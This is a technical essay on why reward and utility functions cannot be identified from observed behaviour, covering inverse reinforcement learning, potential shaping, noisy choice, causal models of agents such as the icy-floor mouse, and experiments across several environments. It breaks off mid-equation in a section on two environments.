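# Why reward and utility functions cannot be identified from behaviour, and when calling something an optimiser says anything

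## Policies, rewards, best responses and causal models

People often explain what a system does by naming something it maximises. Economists explain a firm's prices by its pursuit of profit, and computer scientists build chess programs that choose moves by their prospects of winning. Such an explanation combines a numerical score of states, actions or outcomes with the claim that the system acts to maximise the expected total of that score, meaning its probability-weighted average. Economists tend to call the score a utility function, and computer scientists tend to call it a reward function.

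This recipe applies to more than firms and chess programs. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. If each outcome is scored by how little water gets through, no other stone could do better, and they call the stone accidentally optimal. A creature that only twitches, the example in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also maximises something, since every behaviour maximises some utility function. So does a mouse that runs towards cheese. Since a stone and a mouse can both be described as maximisers, the question is what the description adds to a record of what each does.

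An intuitive answer is that the mouse would run somewhere else if the cheese were somewhere else, while the stone would stay the same size in a wider pipe. Kenton and colleagues similarly contrast the stone with a firm, which would probably change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. To make this intuition exact, we need the theory of sequential decisions to define "maximises" and the theory of causal models to define "would do something else if".

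### Environment, reward and policy

The standard model of sequential decisions is the Markov decision process, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out for readers from both economics and computer science. At each step the system is in a state s and takes an action a. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state will be s′. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor make up the environment. The reward function r(s, a) assigns a number to each action in each state. It is kept separate from the environment because an observer can often measure how the world responds to actions but cannot directly observe a reward.

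A policy, written π, is the rule by which the system acts. For each state it gives the probability of each available action, so a policy may be random, and a deterministic rule is the special case in which one action has probability 1. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations, which is a different sense.) The value of a policy, starting from state s, is the expected discounted sum of rewards

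V_π(s) = E_π[ r(s₀, a₀) + β r(s₁, a₁) + β² r(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ],

and an optimal policy is one for which this value is as large as possible.

The optimal policy depends on the environment as well as the reward. Suppose a system can collect a reward of 1 now, or wait two steps and collect 3. With a discount factor of β = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43, so the optimal policy waits. With β = 0.5, waiting is worth only 0.75, so the optimal policy takes the 1, even though the rewards are the same.

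For longer problems one can avoid adding up whole futures by using Bellman's equation,

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + β Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states. It defines the best achievable value of a state through the best achievable values of the states that may follow. As long as β is below 1 the equation has exactly one solution, and an optimal policy takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum. Generically a single action does so, and the optimal policy is then deterministic. If several actions tie, any random mixture of them is optimal as well.

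People and animals seldom look deterministic to an observer. Rawat and Rust explain that econometricians reconcile this with the theory by assuming that the analyst sees only part of the state the decision-maker sees, so a deterministic choice looks random to the analyst. This is an assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, and it cannot be inferred from the behaviour alone.

In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward and a program searches for a good policy by trial and error. In chess, for instance, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, and according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*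 (2024), nobody can realistically remove this ambiguity in full, except possibly in very narrow domains.

### Best responses

An optimal policy is defined for a fixed environment. When other parties are also choosing policies, the corresponding idea is the best response, which is a policy that maximises expected utility with everything else, including their policies, held fixed.

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) illustrates its formalism with the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players each choose between the opera and a football match. If both choose the opera, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose football, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0. Suppose the second player chooses the opera with probability r. The first player's expected payoff is then 2r from the opera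 and 1 − r from football, so the unique best response is the opera if r is above 1/3 and football if r is below 1/3. When r is exactly 1/3, both options have an expected payoff of 2/3, and every policy of the first player is a best response, including tossing a coin.

Ties of this sort matter a good deal for the question of the stone and the mouse, because a policy is a best response whenever no other policy does better, even if many do equally well.

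### The mouse as a causal model

Kenton and colleagues base much of their argument on a small example in which a mouse starts in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses to go left or right, and this choice is D. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it aimed for with probability p and slips to the opposite one with probability 1 − p. Its final position is X. Cheese lies on the right with probability q and on the left with probability 1 − q. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. This environment has a single step, so discounting plays no part.

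A structural causal model describes such a system by giving each variable a function that computes it from its direct causes and a noise term. A noise term is a random input that belongs to one variable alone and is independent of the other noise terms. Here D is the direct cause of X, and X is the direct cause of U. The noise term of X determines whether the mouse slips, and that of U determines where the cheese lies. The functions and the noise probabilities together determine the probability of every combination of values.

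Causal models can also be used to answer questions about tampering. A hard intervention, written do(X = right), replaces the function for X with a constant and leaves all the other functions unchanged, as if someone lifted the mouse and set it down on the right-hand square. The resulting probabilities are called the interventional distribution. Under do(X = right), the mouse gets the cheese with probability q, whichever way it had meant to go. A soft intervention replaces the function with another function. For example, putting grit on the ice would raise p, but X would still depend on D.

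Intervening on a variable is different from observing it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2023) discusses a worker who is either hard-working or lazy and who decides whether to go to university, which is more of a burden for lazy workers. If hard-working people go more often, observing that a worker has a degree is evidence that they are hard-working. Forcing a worker to take a degree provides no such evidence, because the intervention cuts the link from temperament to education.

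The expected utility of each of the mouse's choices follows from the set-up. Because U is either 0 or 1, its expected value is simply the probability of getting the cheese. If the mouse goes right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It arrives on the right and the cheese is there, which has probability pq; or it slips to the left and the cheese happens to be on the left, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Therefore

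EU(right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If it goes left, it either slips to the right and finds the cheese there, or arrives on the left and finds it there:

EU(left) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q).

Kenton and colleagues set p = 0.75 and q = 0.9. Going right then has an expected utility of 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and going left has 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.30. A mouse that goes right with probability r has an expected utility of 0.30 + 0.40r, which is largest at r = 1, so the best response is always to go right. For any p and q, the two expected utilities add up to 1, and the utility of going right minus that of going left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1). If one of p and q is above 0.5 and the other is below it, this difference is negative and the best response is to go left.

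### Object variables and mechanism variables

So far p and q are fixed numbers, and the model includes the mouse's choice D but not its policy. It therefore cannot represent the intuition about the mouse, which concerns what happens to its policy when p or q changes. Hammond and colleagues add a second layer of variables that can, for games with any number of players. The original variables (D, X and U) are object variables, which describe what happens. Each has a mechanism variable, which sets how it depends on its causes. In the plain-language account by Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), *Discovering when an agent is present in a system*, the three mechanism variables of the mouse's world are its policy, the iciness of the floor and the distribution of the cheese. These are usually written with a tilde: D̃ for the policy, X̃ for the iciness (the value of p) and Ũ for the cheese distribution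 (the value of q).

The new layer allows arrows between mechanisms. Much of causal modelling rules these out by assuming that mechanisms are independent, meaning that each stays the same whatever the others are. This assumption is sound for many physical systems. Kenton and colleagues give the example of altitude and air temperature. Countries lie at different altitudes, but the same law links altitude to temperature in all of them. The assumption fails for a mouse that knows its surroundings, because its policy depends on p and q. The model therefore has arrows from X̃ and Ũ to D̃.

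A setting for a variable assigns values, by intervention, to every mechanism variable except that variable's own. A setting for the mouse's policy is thus a pair of values for p and q. For each setting, a rationality relation lists the policies that an agent with a given utility function may adopt. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response, but other relations are allowed. Hammond and colleagues point out that one could define a relation under which every player picks the action that minimises its expected utility, though hardly anyone would call that rational.

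The mechanism variables, unlike the object variables, may depend on one another cyclically. In the battle of the sexes, each player's policy is a best response to the other's, and three pairs of policies meet this condition: both players always choose the opera, both always choose football, or the first player chooses the opera with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3.

The two groups differ over where utility belongs. In the mouse's world, U is a variable in the causal graph. Jørgensen and colleagues prefer to keep utility outside the graph, as a function of the object variables. They argue that two agents may care about the same fact in opposite ways, with one wanting more bicycles in the world and the other fewer. Two utility variables would then be logically related, and a causal graph should not present that relation as causal. Their convention also makes it easy to try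 different utility functions on a fixed system. The choice makes no difference for the mouse, because the utility function can take the value of U.

### Changes that a system can adapt to

An intervention can change either a mechanism or an object variable, and the results may differ greatly. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that the mouse plays the same game repeatedly and learns only from earlier rounds. A change to a mechanism holds in every round, so the mouse can adapt to it. The mouse cannot anticipate a change to an object variable, which happens in a single round after learning has finished. If the mouse has learned to go right and the cheese is then placed on the left for one round, the mouse still chooses right and gets the cheese only if it slips, with probability 0.25. If the cheese is on the left in every round, the mouse can learn to go left and get it with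 probability 0.75. Measuring a mechanism also takes many rounds, because little can be learned about a policy from a single run to the right. Strictly, an exact measurement would need infinitely many rounds.

An intervention at any level can be hard or soft, as *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) sets out. A hard intervention on the mouse's policy fixes it, for example by training the mouse to go left whatever happens. A soft intervention replaces the rationality relation, for example by giving the mouse a distaste for cheese, so that it still responds to p and q but in a different way.

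When several parties interact, the same intervention can have quite different effects depending on who learns of it in time to respond. In the job market described by Hammond and colleagues, half of the workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A worker gains 5 from getting a job, but going to university loses a hard worker 1 and a lazy worker 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker. The only information available to its automated hiring system is whether the worker has a degree. Suppose everyone goes to university and the system hires only graduates. Neither side would then gain by changing its own policy alone.

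Now suppose a lottery sends a random half of the workers to university. If the lottery comes as a surprise, the system still hires only graduates, and a worker's expected utility is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75. If the firm learns of the lottery before it sets its hiring policy, it can work out that a degree is no evidence of temperament. Hiring everyone then gives it 0.5 on average and hiring nobody gives it −0.5, so it hires everyone. The worker's expected utility becomes 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. Hammond and colleagues call an intervention like the surprise lottery post-policy, and one the firm learns of before setting its policy pre-policy. They model pre-policy interventions as interventions on mechanism variables, because only then can they affect the other players' policies.

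## Which rewards fit the behaviour seen in one environment

Suppose an observer knows a system's policy and environment exactly, and asks which reward functions make that policy optimal. More data would not help, so any remaining ambiguity lies in the relation between rewards and behaviour. Ng and Russell answered this question in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* for rewards that depend only on the state.

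### The theorem for state rewards

Write R for the list of state rewards, where R(s) is what the system receives for each step it spends in state s. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s holds the probabilities of the next state when the system takes a in s. Let P_π be the matching matrix for a deterministic policy π, so that its row for s comes from the matrix of whichever action π takes there. The theorem, as Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it, is that π is optimal for R exactly when

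(P_π − P_a)(I − βP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Here I is the identity matrix, and the inequality has to hold in every state.

In the formula, (I − βP_π)⁻¹R is the value V of following π. This follows from V = R + βP_πV, which says that the value is the reward now plus the discounted expected value of the next state. The inverse equals I + βP_π + β²P_π² + …, so V is the sum of the current reward and the discounted expected rewards of all later steps. Multiplying V by P_a gives, for each state, the expected value of the next state if the system takes a once and follows π from then on. Multiplying by P_π gives the same quantity for the policy's own action. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to a better next state.

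In the university lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives this from Bellman's equation. A policy is optimal exactly when its action in each state maximises R(s) plus β times the expected value of the next state. R(s) is the same for every action, so only the expected value of the next state affects which action is best. This step requires the reward to depend only on the state, because a reward that varied with the action would also affect the choice.

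The inequalities are linear in R, with one for each state and each alternative action. Any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of two solutions, so the solutions form a convex cone. This cone always contains the constant rewards. If the reward is c in every state, then V is c/(1 − β) everywhere, so every action leads to the same value and the left-hand side is zero. A constant reward is therefore consistent with every policy in every environment.

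### Two states and two actions

A world with two states, 1 and 2, shows how much the cone can vary. It has two actions, "stay" and "switch", which always succeed. The rewards in the two states are R1 and R2.

The policy "go to state 2 and stay" has values V(2) = R2/(1 − β) and V(1) = R1 + βV(2), so V(2) − V(1) = R2 − R1. In both states, the policy's action leads to state 2 and the alternative leads to state 1. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when V(2) ≥ V(1), which is equivalent to R2 ≥ R1.

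Under the policy "always switch", the values satisfy V(1) = R1 + βV(2) and V(2) = R2 + βV(1), so V(1) − V(2) = (R1 − R2)/(1 + β). Leaving state 1 is optimal only if V(2) is at least V(1), and leaving state 2 is optimal only if V(1) is at least V(2), so both are optimal only when R1 = R2. The only state rewards that fit are constant, and constant rewards fit any other policy equally well. An observer who allowed only state rewards could say nothing informative about a system that always switches, even though its behaviour is perfectly regular. The same is true of "always stay".

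A reward on actions that gives 1 for switching and 0 for staying explains the pacing. A system that always switches gets 1 at every step, and would get 1 less each time it stayed. The same construction works for any deterministic policy in any environment. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that one can give any positive reward to the observed action in each state and zero to the others. Setting the positive reward to 1 gives the utility that rewards the act itself.

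Whether a behaviour has an informative explanation depends on which rewards are allowed. If rewards may depend only on states, some behaviours have no explanation except a constant reward, but if rewards may depend on actions, every deterministic behaviour has an informative one. The distinction between state and action rewards is partly the modeller's choice, because the modeller decides what counts as a state. If the state records the previous room as well as the present one, a state reward can be given for having just changed rooms, which makes "always switch" optimal.

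### Where the ambiguity comes from

Even when informative rewards exist, several usually fit, for reasons that differ in importance.

A constant reward fits any behaviour, so a system with a constant reward may behave exactly like one with an informative reward. A method that always recognises the constant reward must then get the informative one wrong. Amin and Singh therefore ask a method to recover every non-constant reward, and they accept any output when the true reward is constant.

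Rescaling and shifting are less of a problem, because they don't change which policies are optimal in any environment. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is like counting in cents rather than dollars, and adding the same number to every state's reward gives the system something it receives whatever it does. For example, Amin and Singh note that the state rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) give the same optimal policies in every environment. They also prove the converse, that two non-constant state rewards that give the same optimal policies in every environment differ only by a positive factor and a shift. Setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1 removes this ambiguity. In the two-state world, that leaves only (0, 1), (1, 0) and the constant reward, so the policy "go to state 2 and stay" rules out (1, 0) but not the constant reward.

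With more states, the same behaviour may fit rewards that are substantively different. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that moves from place A to place B, perhaps because it likes B and perhaps because it dislikes A. If there are only two places, these explanations differ only by a shift, so they are the same reward. Adding a third place, C, makes them different. Suppose that every place is one step from every other and the agent always goes to B and stays there. The theorem then requires only that the reward at B be at least as high as the rewards at A and C. Liking B gives rewards of (0, 1, 0) for A, B and C. Disliking A gives (−1, 0, 0), or (0, 1, 1) after the shift. Both fit, but if someone closed B, an agent at A that disliked A would go to C, while an agent that merely liked B would have no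 reason to move. As Shehab and colleagues describe it, Ng and Russell's method chooses, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the next-best alternative by the widest margin. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, that rule picks liking B, even though the behaviour is equally consistent with both.

Potential shaping is a further source of ambiguity, and it arises when the reward may depend on each step as a whole. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a into

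r(s, a, s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The first step of a run now brings an extra βΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second brings an extra βΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), which discounting turns into β²Φ(s₂) − βΦ(s₁). The two βΦ(s₁) terms cancel, the same happens between each later pair of steps, and the total change over the whole run is −Φ(s₀). A system cannot choose its starting state, so this change is the same for every policy and leaves their ranking as it was. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this holds whatever the transition probabilities are.

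Shaped rewards can look very different from the original. In the two-state world with β = 0.9, let state 2 give a reward of 1 and state 1 a reward of 0. With potentials of 0 for state 1 and 10 for state 2, the shaped reward is 9 for moving from 1 to 2, −9 for moving back and 0 for staying in either state. The system it describes benefits only from getting to state 2, not from being there. Potentials of 9 and 10, which are the best achievable values of the two states, give a reward of 0 for each action that the optimal policy takes and −0.9 for each action that it avoids. Adding 0.9 and dividing by 0.9 gives the reward for the act itself, which is 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for each one it avoids. In this environment, an observer who sees the system go to state 2 and stay cannot tell whether its goal is to be in state 2 or to take exactly those actions.

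### Noisy choice

The theorem applies to systems that never take an inferior action. If a system in the two-state world chose at random in even one state, its choices would be optimal only if both next states were equally good, so the only state rewards that fit would be the same in both states. Most work on human and animal behaviour therefore assumes that the subject sometimes takes inferior actions.

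The usual model, called entropy-regularised, adds a bonus for randomness. At each step the system receives its reward plus λ times the entropy of its policy in the current state. Entropy is −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s), which is zero when one action is certain and greatest when all are equally likely. The best policy is then

π(a | s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ],

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + βE[V(s′)] is the value of taking a, and V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ) is the value of the state. Every action has some chance of occurring, better actions are more likely, and as λ approaches zero the system approaches strict optimality. Setting λ = 1 merely fixes the unit of reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging then gives

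r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − βE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π and the transition probabilities but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that the behaviour places no constraint on V at all. For any function v of the state, the reward

r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − βE[v(s′)]

makes π the optimal noisy policy and v its value function, and it is the only reward that does both.

The proof uses the gap g between the true value function for this reward and the chosen v. Substituting the reward into the formula for V shows that exp(g(s)) is an average, over actions, of exp(βE[g(s′)]). In the state where g is smallest, this average is at least exp(β min g), so min g ≥ β min g, and since β is below 1, min g cannot be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g cannot be positive, so g is zero everywhere.

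Counting unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one value of v for each state. The term v(s) − βE[v(s′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over the next state.

Suppose a system in the two-state world usually heads for state 2. In state 1 it switches with probability 0.8, and in state 2 it stays with probability 0.8. Let β be 0.9 again. The rewards in each row below reproduce these probabilities exactly.

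| Reward | Stay in 1 | Switch in 1 | Stay in 2 | Switch in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the state only | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Logarithm of the policy | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| Staying always pays 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 |

Noise makes the behaviour more informative in one respect. Under strict optimality, the policy "go to state 2 and stay" showed only that R2 was at least R1. With noise, if the reward depends on the state alone, R2 must exceed R1 by log 4 divided by 0.9, or 1.54, because the frequency of departures from the policy shows how much reward they lose. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explains that, in general, a state reward is identifiable up to a constant only if the actions lead to sufficiently different next states. If every action led to the same next states, the system would choose each action equally often, whatever the rewards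 were.

The constant reward also no longer fits every behaviour. It makes all actions equally good, so in this model it implies that both actions have probability 0.5, which is wrong for a system that switches with probability 0.8. Some behaviour now fits no state reward at all. If the system switched with probability 0.8 in both states, state 2 would have to be a better next state than state 1 when the system is in state 1, and a worse one when it is in state 2. No state reward can satisfy both conditions.

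Rewards on actions still fit every policy that gives each action a nonzero probability. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, point out that the simplest such reward is the logarithm of the policy. With this reward, every state has value v = 0, because the action probabilities in each state add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The system gains nothing from reaching one state rather than another, and its more probable actions have higher rewards. This reward is the noisy counterpart of the utility that rewards the act itself. Moving from strict to noisy optimality therefore removes one explanation that fits everything, but not this one.

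### The same result in econometrics

Economists studied this problem earlier as dynamic discrete choice. In their models, the state includes a random extra payoff for each action, which the analyst cannot see. If these extras follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities have the same form as under an entropy bonus. Kang proves that, with suitable units, the two models share the same equations for values and policies. A record of states and actions therefore cannot show whether a system varies its behaviour because of hidden influences or because it gains from randomness.

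In dynamic discrete choice, two payoff functions give the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by a term of the form Φ(s) − βE[Φ(s′)]. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with the proof and cites earlier work on the problem by Rust (1994). Cao and colleagues later obtained the same result for entropy-regularised decision processes.

Econometricians usually respond by fixing the payoff of one action in each state, called the anchor action. One candidate, which van der Laan and colleagues mention, is an outside option, such as buying nothing, whose immediate payoff the analyst can reasonably set to zero. If the anchor pays zero, the rest follows in three steps. The anchor's probability and its transition probabilities give an equation for the value of each state,

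V(s) = −log π(anchor | s) + βE[V(s′)],

where the expectation assumes that the system takes the anchor action. The ratios of the other actions' probabilities to the anchor's give the differences in Q. Subtracting the discounted future value from Q leaves the reward. The last row of the table comes from this procedure with "stay" as the anchor. The equation for state 1 is V(1) = 1.61 + 0.9V(1), so V(1) is 16.09, and in the same way V(2) is 2.23. The reward for switching in state 1 is then −0.22 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 13.86.

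van der Laan and colleagues generalise the method. The analyst may fix the average reward in each state under any reference policy, and exactly one reward then fits. They also treat the discount factor as known, because finding it from choices takes further assumptions or further data.

### Which assumptions narrow the range

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Skalse and Abate, gives a complete classification of the rewards that fit the behaviour under each behavioural model. The reward can depend on the state, the action and the next state. Noisy choice then determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, which is any change that leaves the expected reward of each action in each state the same. For example, if an action leads to a win or a loss with equal probability, a reward of 10 for the win and 0 for the loss has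 the same effect on choice as a reward of 5 for either. Rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value. The result also holds for a second noisy model, in which the choice probabilities depend on how much each action would be worth if the agent acted optimally afterwards.

Many more rewards fit the behaviour if the system is assumed to be strictly optimal. One can pick any value function, give each optimal action the reward that this value function requires, and give every other action any lower reward. This result assumes that when several actions are optimal, the system takes each of them with nonzero probability. Under that assumption, a constant reward fits only a system that sometimes takes every available action in every state. Without it, Skalse and Abate show, the behaviour does not determine even which policies are optimal for the reward. A constant reward therefore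 fits all behaviour only if a system that is indifferent between its actions may choose among them in any way.

A deadline can help to identify a reward that stays the same over time. Cao and colleagues consider a system that acts for a fixed number of steps and then receives a known final reward. Its policy changes as the deadline approaches because fewer steps remain, which helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. They show that the per-step reward is then identifiable up to a constant, provided that the system can reach every state in the same number of steps and that different courses of action divide its time among the states in sufficiently different ways. The benefit disappears if the per-step reward may change over time, since the observer can then choose a new v for every step. Shehab and colleagues address that case by looking for the reward that changes least often.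 Their algorithm is guaranteed to find it, but they have to assume that a reward with fewer changes is preferable, which they justify as a form of Occam's razor.

The ambiguity remains when states and actions are continuous, as with the position of a robot arm. The appendix to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that behaviour in this setting identifies the reward only up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to the reward in situations the system never meets. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a machine-learning method that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, is designed to separate the fitted score into reward and potential. Kang shows that, even when training succeeds perfectly, the method recovers only the logarithm of the policy. Recovering a reward requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only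 on the state and that each action's outcome is certain.

### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is harmless for many purposes. Under noisy choice, all rewards that fit the behaviour rank policies in the same order, as long as the environment stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that these rewards also agree on how much better one policy is than another, so an analyst can use the logarithm of the policy in place of the true reward. The rewards give the same predictions of what the system would do if someone removed some of its options, such as a treatment from a doctor's list. Strict optimality does not support such predictions. For example, the behaviour of the agent that always went to B does not show how it ranks the places it never chooses.

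Applications differ in how far they depart from the original environment. Rawat and Rust describe a system that inferred drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to recommend routes. Recommending routes on roads where people already drive is close to the harmless case. They also describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues that used a model of Danish car owners to predict the effects of tax rates with almost no precedent in Denmark. Here the reward has to support predictions about conditions outside the data. Cao and colleagues trace this concern to the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so the old rules are a poor guide to the new ones.

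The three rewards in the table all fit the original behaviour perfectly, but they imply different behaviour once the actions have different effects. Suppose "stay" and "switch" are buttons, and someone rewires them so that "switch" leaves the system where it is and "stay" moves it. If the reward depends on the state, state 2 is still better, so the system presses "switch" in state 1 with probability 0.2. If the reward is the logarithm of the old policy, the wiring is irrelevant and the probability is still 0.8. If pressing "stay" always gives a reward of 0, pressing "switch" in state 1 gives 13.86 each time, and the system will almost always press it.

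The predictions differ because the rewards are attached to different things. If the observer had attached the 13.86 to the movement from state 1 to state 2 instead of to the button, the third reward would be a shaped version of the first and would also predict 0.2. But in the original environment, pressing the button and making the movement always went together, so the observer cannot tell from the behaviour which one is rewarded. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, some reward that fits the old behaviour has the wrong optimal policies in the new environment.

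Even a tiny change in the discount factor causes a similar problem. If a reward is shaped for a discount factor β but optimised with another, β′, the added terms no longer cancel completely, which leaves an extra reward of (β − β′)Φ(s′) for each arrival in a state s′. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so this extra reward can outweigh the original one. Suppose state 2 gives a reward of 1, states 1 and 2 have potentials of 1,000 and 0, and the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.89. Each arrival in state 1 now brings an extra 10, and the optimal policy changes from going to state 2 to going to state 1.

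These are worst cases. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and show that, after any change in the transition probabilities, two rewards that both fit the old behaviour can be at the full distance of 1. This rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that a typical inferred reward fails so badly. Most analysts would reject a potential of 1,000 as implausible in a world where the other rewards are 0 and 1, but they would be relying on an assumption about rewards that did not come from the behaviour.

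The same applies to the economists' anchor. Kang calls it a normalisation rather than a restriction, because for any noisy policy there is a reward that fits it and gives the anchor action a payoff of zero. That is correct for a single environment, but once the buttons are rewired, the prediction depends on the choice of anchor. An analyst then needs either a reason to believe that the anchor action has the assumed payoff or, as Amin and Singh propose, observations of the same system in more than one environment.

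## What more environments settle, and what depends on assumed rationality

An observer who watches the same system in several environments can keep only the rewards that fit its behaviour in all of them. Each environment adds inequalities from Ng and Russell's theorem, so the set of remaining rewards may shrink but never grows. Amin and Singh asked how small this set can become if the observer designs the environments.

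### Which ambiguity experiments can remove

Amin and Singh's answer depends on when two rewards count as different. They call two state rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same set of optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, transition probabilities and discount factor. No experiment can distinguish equivalent rewards, which differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. They call this ambiguity representational. They call ambiguity between non-equivalent rewards experimental, because it comes from the particular environments the observer has used.

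They illustrate experimental ambiguity with an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x and stops there. x may be the only rewarding square, or another square, y, may give a smaller reward, with the agent passing through it whenever a shortest path to x allows. Moving the walls can show which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In another, y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and the agent goes to y. With a discount factor of 0.8, the seven extra steps multiply the value of x by 0.8⁷, so y must be worth at least 21 per cent of x.

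An observer can measure a reward as precisely as they like by offering a well-designed series of choices. Take three outcomes worth 0, x and 1, where x is unknown. The observer offers a choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The gamble has an expected reward of p, so a system that maximises expected reward accepts it when p is above x and declines it when p is below x. Suppose x is 0.3. At p = 0.5 the system gambles, so x is at most 0.5. At p = 0.25 it takes the certain outcome, so x is at least 0.25. If the observer always sets p at the midpoint of the remaining range, each choice halves that range. After seven choices, x must lie between 0.297 and 0.305, a range of 1/128.

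With more states, the observer first has to find the best and worst ones. Amin and Singh pair off the states and build an environment where the system can stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which has the higher reward. All the pairs fit into one environment, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst. The observer then turns the best and worst states into dead ends. In every other state, the system can either stay or take a gamble that leads to one of the two dead ends. The observer can test all these states in one environment, using a different probability for each state's gamble.

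With 128 states, seven environments are enough to find the best state, seven more to find the worst, and another seven to place every remaining reward within a range of 1/128, for a total of 21. In general, the number needed grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

This observer can change how the world works at will, which Amin and Singh themselves consider unrealistic. For an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments, they propose a greedy rule: choose the environment that guarantees the largest reduction in the range of rewards still consistent with the system's behaviour, however uninformative its behaviour there turns out to be. They tested the rule on mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where one square gave a reward of 10, five gave 1 and the rest gave nothing. The best method that used a single maze still misjudged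 at least one square's reward by more than 5. They report that choosing a series of mazes by the greedy rule identifies the reward effectively.

### The constant reward survives every experiment

None of this rules out the constant reward, because it fits every policy in every environment. A system that gambled at p = 0.5 and declined at p = 0.25 may value the middle outcome at 0.3. Or it may value all three outcomes equally and have chosen for no reason. No number of further choices would settle which is true.

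By Amin and Singh's definition, the constant reward is not equivalent to any other, since no other reward makes every policy optimal. But the observer sees only the policy that the system adopts, not the whole set of optimal policies. An indifferent system could adopt the same policy as a system with x = 0.3.

An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge systems with real goals, so Amin and Singh accept any answer when the true reward is constant. They add that people usually study agents they already believe to have goals. That is a sensible reason for the definition to exclude the constant reward, but it is not evidence against that reward, which no data refute.

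The halving procedure does not test whether the system has a goal. Each answer selects one half of the remaining range, so any sequence of seven answers leads to some value of x, even if the system answers by tossing a coin. A test requires choices that the estimate already predicts. For example, a system with x near 0.3 should gamble at p = 0.6 and decline at p = 0.1. If it declined at 0.6 after gambling at 0.5, and had earlier chosen the best outcome over the worst, only a constant reward would fit its choices.

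If the system passes ten such tests, the constant reward still fits its behaviour. Someone who assumes that an indifferent system chooses by tossing a fair coin can reject indifference because the chance of ten passes would be only 1 in 1,024. That conclusion depends on the coin-toss assumption, which does not follow from strict optimality.

### Two environments under noisy choice

The noisy-choice model does supply such an assumption, since under it an indifferent system takes all its actions equally often. A single environment then leaves one free number v(s) for each state, and Cao and colleagues prove that a second environment can fix these numbers. The reward has to be the same in both environments, so

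log π(a | s) + v(s) − βE[v(s′)] = log π_new(a | s) + v_new(s) − β_new E_new[v_new(s′)],

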